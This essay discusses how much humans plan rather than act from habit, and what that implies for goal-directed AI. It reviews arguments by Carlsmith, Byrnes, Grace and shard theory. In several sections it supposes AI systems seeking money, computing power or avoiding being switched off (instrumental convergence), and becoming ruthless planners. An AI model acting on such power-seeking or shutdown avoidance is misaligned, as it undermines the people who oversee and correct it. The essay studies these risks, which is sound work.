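*U* = *w* × (value for the goal) + (1 − *w*) × (strength of the habit).

Suppose chopping onions has a value of 0.8 for making dinner and no habit strength, while checking the phone has a value of 0.1 and a habit strength of 0.9. If *w*, the weight given to value rather than habit, is 0.5, chopping scores 0.40 and the phone scores 0.50, so the simulated cook picks up the phone. If *w* is 0.7, chopping scores 0.56 and the phone scores 0.34, so the cook chops the onions. Each simulated person has their own usual *w*, which falls when they are stressed or exhausted or have too much on their mind.

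The researchers asked 94 people which of two sequences of behaviour looked more human. Raters preferred simulated people with habits to simulated people who only pursued goals. When the alternative was real human behaviour, they chose the simulation 43.4% of the time in one comparison and 46.3% in the other, where 50% would mean no preference. Habits therefore seem to make simulated behaviour more believable, but a rater can find it convincing that someone picks up a phone halfway through cooking without knowing what causes real people to do it.

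In one set of runs, 41% of actions were habitual when the simulated people started in a normal state, and 53% when they started under strain. The 41% is close to the 43% in the Texas diaries but does not support that estimate, because Bao and colleagues could have raised or lowered their figure by changing *w*.

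## Arguments from human behaviour to goal-directed AI

Bao and colleagues' simulated people had habits because the researchers built those habits in. It is less clear how advanced AI systems will behave when developers only train them to be useful, and people who write about AI risk often look to humans for clues. Some emphasise how much humans have achieved by planning, while others emphasise how loosely most people pursue their goals.

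The question matters because a system that works out how to reach a goal may try to get money or computing power, or to avoid being switched off, since these would help with almost any goal. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. A system that only gives learned responses to familiar situations would not have this reason to do those things.

Writers on both sides often treat three questions as one: how often a system plans (*frequency*), how well it can plan when it does (*capacity*), and how much of its other behaviour its plans control (*reach*).

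| Property | What is known about people |
|---|---|
| Frequency | People planned at most about 30% to 35% of the behaviours in Rebar and colleagues' survey as they began them |
| Capacity | Trained players look about six steps ahead in four-in-a-row |
| Reach | Nobody has measured it, but in an invented example two hours of comparing routes settled 575 hours of driving |

People's capacity for planning, how often they use it, and how much their plans affect can vary separately. A retired grandmaster who plays one game a month has a great capacity for planning, but she seldom uses it and her plans affect only the game. A couple who spend one evening deciding to move to Canada may plan clumsily and only once, but their decision affects where they live, work and shop for the next twenty years.

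### A little planning that redirects the rest

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses *agentic planning* to mean using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. One of his standard examples is planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. A system that only writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify, because it isn't using the plan to pursue an objective of its own.

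This is close to planning in the sense used here, but Carlsmith requires only that a system behave enough like a planner for people to predict its behaviour by treating it as one. He does not assume that it plans all the time. He notes that people don't either, and that much of what they do can seem more like pulling a hand away from a hot stove than planning a trip.

An argument from human success can be built on this definition:

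1. People can transform their surroundings largely because they can plan.
2. They plan only some of the time, but their plans redirect their habits.
3. AI systems that do the most demanding human work will also need to plan.
4. Such systems will therefore pursue goals by planning, even if most of their behaviour is routine.

Plans can plausibly redirect habits. On the morning the bridge closed, the commuter planned for three minutes, then relied on practised driving skills to follow a different road. Shallice and Burgess's patients also show how badly a day can go when someone reasons well but cannot organise it. These cases show that a little planning can affect a lot of behaviour, but not that it usually does.

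It is harder to say how much of human success comes from planning. Carlsmith cites Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider as signs of humans' unusual control over their environment, but he credits learning, communication and inherited culture as well as planning. He also notes that a person with no education or help would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

The step from people to machines is the weakest in the argument, and Carlsmith warns against it. He thinks people who argued that AI would need a certain ability for a task because humans use it have a poor record. For example, when he wrote, it was unclear whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft well, planned at all, though one might have expected the game to require high-level planning.

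Carlsmith relies mainly on a different argument, that planning is useful. It helps most in complicated, unfamiliar situations with few chances for trial and error, such as launching a product or running a military campaign. Companies and governments want AI for such work, so they have a reason to build systems that plan. This argument doesn't depend on how often people plan.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, makes a bolder claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. A system could not run innovative companies for years or invent a new science by acting at random, and he thinks that in practice it could do so in only two ways. It could search for actions that achieve its goals, which he calls consequentialism, or it could imitate people who already know what to do.

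Byrnes believes that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and that imitation cannot take them far beyond what people have already done. But humans invented language, science and industry with nobody to copy, using much the same brains as their ancestors in Africa. He concludes that an AI capable of similar progress would have to rely on consequentialism, and would be ruthless unless somebody found a way to prevent it.

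The history of invention suggests that something has to select ideas by their results. It is weaker evidence for planning, because what Byrnes calls consequentialism includes reinforcement learning as well as model-based planning. A potter who happens to leave some pots in the kiln longer, sells them all and keeps doing it has learned from results without predicting them. If apprentices copied such discoveries for thirty generations, their pottery could become excellent without anyone having planned it.

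A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that an AI might imitate the process by which people invent things, and learn their restraint too. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but cannot imitate Joe's way of learning well enough to apply it to an entirely new subject. Whether he is right depends on how language models generalise from their training, so evidence about people cannot settle it. The commenter also said that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning. If so, imitation may explain less of what these models can do, but this would not weaken Byrnes's warning, because he expects reinforcement learning to produce ruthlessness.

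### Ability without strong goals

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace argues that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that a system can be useful without having much of it. A *utility maximiser*, at one extreme, always does whatever scores highest on a single consistent scale of value, given its beliefs. It has a reason to control anything that affects its score. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with red cubes, but they would still compete for the energy to make them.

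No real system can do all the calculations this would take. Grace calls anything that pushes towards a goal without maximising a *pseudo-agent*, and she includes people. A *weak pseudo-agent* makes an outcome more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it or changing itself to pursue it more consistently. Her argument can be set out as follows, with the human case given more weight than she gives it:

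1. A system is dangerous if it takes every effective opportunity to pursue its goal, as a utility maximiser would.
2. People are very capable without being so consistent.
3. Customers often want systems that behave predictably, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company in unforeseen ways.
4. AI systems can therefore become very capable without pursuing goals strongly enough to be dangerous.

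Habit started about two thirds of the behaviours in Rebar and colleagues' survey, which seems to support the claim about people. But someone can pursue a goal strongly while planning only occasionally. Suppose an accountant spends ten minutes of an eight-hour day working out how to hide a theft, and the rest on routine invoices. Planning takes up about 2% of her working day, but what she plans could ruin the firm. Grace says people already seem enough like utility maximisers to be alarming.

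Grace also imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north when in the hallway. It might do this reliably for years without any tendency to find new ways of keeping the house tidy. This resembles James's picture of a person's day, except that people can work out what to do when something unfamiliar happens.

A robot with only fixed rules would need a great many. If twenty yes-or-no facts about the house mattered, such as whether the door was open or the dog was asleep, there would be over a million combinations (2²⁰). One rule can cover many combinations, but a developer might still be tempted to add a final rule that the robot should work out what to do if no other rule applied. The robot would rarely plan, but its plans could affect anything in the house.

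Systems that don't plan individually can also plan when combined. Carlsmith imagines replacing a chief executive with four systems: one to suggest plans, one to predict their effect on earnings, one to predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and one to divide them into tasks. None of the four needs to have higher earnings as its goal, but the combination would plan for that goal.

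Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work answers some of Grace's objections and that slight changes to the case for risk remove the others. Carlsmith's argument may illustrate such a change, because it does not rely on utility maximisation. It requires only that some planning systems with faulty objectives will seek power in some of the situations they meet.

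Grace can still answer that the amount of goal-directedness matters. Even if commercial pressure or training makes systems more goal-directed, nobody has shown that it makes them goal-directed enough to cause a disaster within a given time. She accepts that developers will probably build systems more goal-directed than is good for society, since other people will bear some of the harm.

Some researchers expect an inconsistent system to make itself more consistent, because inconsistency leaves it worse off. Grace gives an example in which the repair fails. A system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its ranking of oranges and pears is inconsistent, and decides to value them equally. But it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, and it now values bananas and pears equally, so its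 preferences are still circular.

People don't reliably correct such problems either. In Huys and colleagues' experiment, participants stopped thinking ahead when they came to a large loss, even when this cost them money. But this was one short experiment, and a machine that could inspect and change its own workings might correct itself better.

### Why people are seldom ruthless

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), another essay by Byrnes, offers a different explanation of why capable people are usually so moderate. He thinks their brains reward them for winning other people's approval, and even for imagining it. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years has never been one, so the distant reward of being a doctor cannot have trained her to sign up for a chemistry class. On his account, she signs up largely because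 she feels proud today of being on her way to becoming a doctor.

If this is right, people can make long plans and still avoid ruthless ones, because a ruthless plan would usually feel shameful from the first step. Byrnes expects AI systems built on reinforcement learning to lack this reward unless programmers deliberately include it, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Language models are a harder case because they learn from people who have this reward, and the models show some of the same behaviour. He says he doesn't know whether that behaviour will last as the models become more powerful.

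The human evidence neither confirms nor refutes this account. The students in Wood and colleagues' one-day diary study felt pride in fewer than a quarter of their acts. That seems low for a feeling that is supposed to drive nearly every long-term plan, but the researchers did not separate out the acts that belonged to such plans. Byrnes is also describing brief signals that may occur thousands of times a day, and a diary would miss many of them.

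A goal need not concern the distant future. *Foom and Doom 2*, also by Byrnes, considers a system whose goal is for the world to keep a certain property continuously. This goal covers what happens along the way, so the system need not seek power as strongly as one whose goal concerns only some final result. Byrnes presents this as a toy example rather than a safe design, but it shows that a system might plan often and well without accepting every means to its end.

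### Values that begin in particular situations

*Shard theory* gives a different account of where goals come from. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed that human values are *shards*, influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. For example, when a person makes a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to tell a joke. Those thoughts are then more likely to influence what the person does in similar situations.

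Turner and Pope's main example is a baby who likes juice. At first, the taste strengthens only simple actions, such as grabbing a pouch within reach. Later, the baby learns to move around to find the pouch, and eventually to imagine where it might be. The "juice shard" then favours plans that lead to juice, while other shards favour plans that lead to toys or to a parent. Planning is therefore a learned ability that serves all the shards.

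Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. Rewards strengthen whatever thoughts and actions preceded them, in the situation where they occurred.
2. This process creates many separate values, each active in situations like those in which it formed.
3. Planning develops in the same way, as a means of serving these values.
4. An AI system trained with rewards will therefore have several context-dependent values, rather than the single goal of getting as much reward as possible.

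Situations trigger shards, as they do habits, but shards are closer to goals that particular situations bring to mind, such as the man's wish for a curry when he leaves work on a Friday, than to habits in the strict sense. Suppose the baby's parents start filling the usual pouches with water and putting the juice in a cup. A habit would make the baby keep grabbing pouches, at least for a while, whereas a juice shard should make the baby favour the cup as soon as it understands the change.

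Some experiments fit the idea that people learn to plan because planning is useful. Players of four-in-a-row looked further ahead with practice, and the students in Held and colleagues' experiment relied somewhat more on planning after a period in which it had been useful. But these people could already plan, so the experiments don't show that planning originally develops from simpler responses.

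*Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* (2024) finds that shard theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory neglects top-down influences on what people value. A child who hears that the juice has gone off may refuse it without tasting it. Explaining the rules of the two-step task also changed people's choices straight away, before rewards could strengthen a new strategy.

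Critics also point out that many human values are partly heritable, which seems odd if values come from experience. Supporters of shard theory reply that genes can influence how people learn without specifying what they value. Mathematical ability is heritable too, for example, but evolution is unlikely to have built algebra into the brain. This reply explains why heritability doesn't refute shard theory, but it doesn't provide evidence for the theory.

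Shards are also hard to identify, because they have no precise definition and there is no procedure for finding them in a person or a neural network. Turner later reported that a network trained to find cheese in mazes seemed to have more than one goal, depending on the situation. This supports the theory somewhat in a small system, though many other theories of learning would allow for the same result.

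Even if AI values begin as shards, they may not stay that way. A person who wants to be healthy may walk home by a route that avoids the sweet shop. Her desire for sweets then arises less often, so rewards have fewer chances to strengthen it. Supporters of shard theory accept that shards that plan like this will tend to gain control over those that only react. In the discussion below the 2024 essay, its author agreed that advanced AI would very likely need explicit goals, and wondered whether these could develop from simpler shards and begin to govern them. The theory is therefore mainly a claim about how goals form, and gives limited reassurance about how far a mature system's plans will reach.

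*Social agency*, an essay written in 2023 and published in 2026, rejects both shard theory and Byrnes's account of planning. It argues that people have no general ability to plan for the distant future, only a collection of separate behaviours learned from others. For example, a student near the end of school may look at universities because that is what people her age do. On this view, people look more like planners than they are because culture has spread behaviours that happen to work.

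Rats provide evidence that not all planning is learned from culture. They press a lever less as soon as the food it delivers becomes unappealing, and they pause at junctions in a maze to look both ways. They probably didn't learn either behaviour from a culture. But *Social agency* is about plans that extend over months and years, and most planning experiments last seconds or minutes. Such experiments cannot show whether a student choosing a university is planning or copying her friends.

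If the essay is right, an intelligent being does not necessarily plan well for a lifetime, and an intelligent AI system might not either. But a language model learns from an enormous record of what people have done, including how they founded companies and won wars. It might acquire the human collection of planning behaviours from that record, whether or not a general ability to plan underlies them.

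### Machines that can afford to plan

The low frequency of human planning may say little about machines, because people's limits do not all apply to them. Carlsmith points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can run about ten million times faster. Computers can also be as large as warehouses, and they don't get tired after a few hours. He uses the comparison to argue that machines could become far more capable than people, but it also suggests an argument about how often they will plan:

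1. People often act out of habit because planning takes time and attention that they need for other things.
2. Machines can use more computation and memory when these run short.
3. Developers train machines to finish long tasks, for which planning is often useful.
4. Machines will therefore plan more often than people do.

Under the cost-benefit rule, the commuter should not plan every morning, because planning would take her far more time than it saved. A navigation program that needed only three seconds to plan would use 10 minutes over 200 mornings to avoid one 40-minute queue at the bridge. It should therefore plan every morning, even though the bridge closes no more often and the program may give punctuality no more weight than she does.

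This argument depends on planning becoming quick compared with acting. If a machine thinks and acts a hundred times faster than a person, it also loses a hundred times as much work for each second it spends thinking, so the balance between planning and habit stays the same. The advantage of planning grows most where thinking speeds up but the rest of the task doesn't, as when a computer plans a road journey. A company that pays for every second of computation may also prefer a quick, cheap answer.

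More computation also doesn't translate directly into an equal increase in how far ahead a program can plan. If a chess program examined all 30 possible moves at each step, ten million times as much computation would let it look fewer than five steps further ahead (30⁵ is about 24 million). Both programs and people can look further by searching more selectively.

Training can also reduce how often a machine needs to plan, much as practice can for a person. Developers can train a network to immediately give the answers that a slower process of reasoning produced, so that it no longer has to work through familiar problems. Training can have the opposite effect too. The Sokoban network seems to have learned to plan although nobody programmed it to. Which effect dominates probably depends on how often situations recur, and long tasks tend to contain both routine steps and new problems.

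The original goal can still influence people's answers when they answer faster. *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing* (Melnikoff and Kurdi, 2025) challenges the common assumption that people's automatic reactions come from model-free learning and only their deliberate ones from model-based learning. If Melnikoff and Kurdi are right, even a quick feeling that something is good or bad can depend on what that thing leads to.

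Suppose a delivery firm trains a system on millions of planned routes until it can choose a road instantly, then tells it to avoid tolls even if the journey takes longer. If the system keeps choosing the toll road, its earlier planning has become something like a habit. If it changes its route at once, it is still pursuing the firm's goal, even though it may no longer compare routes.
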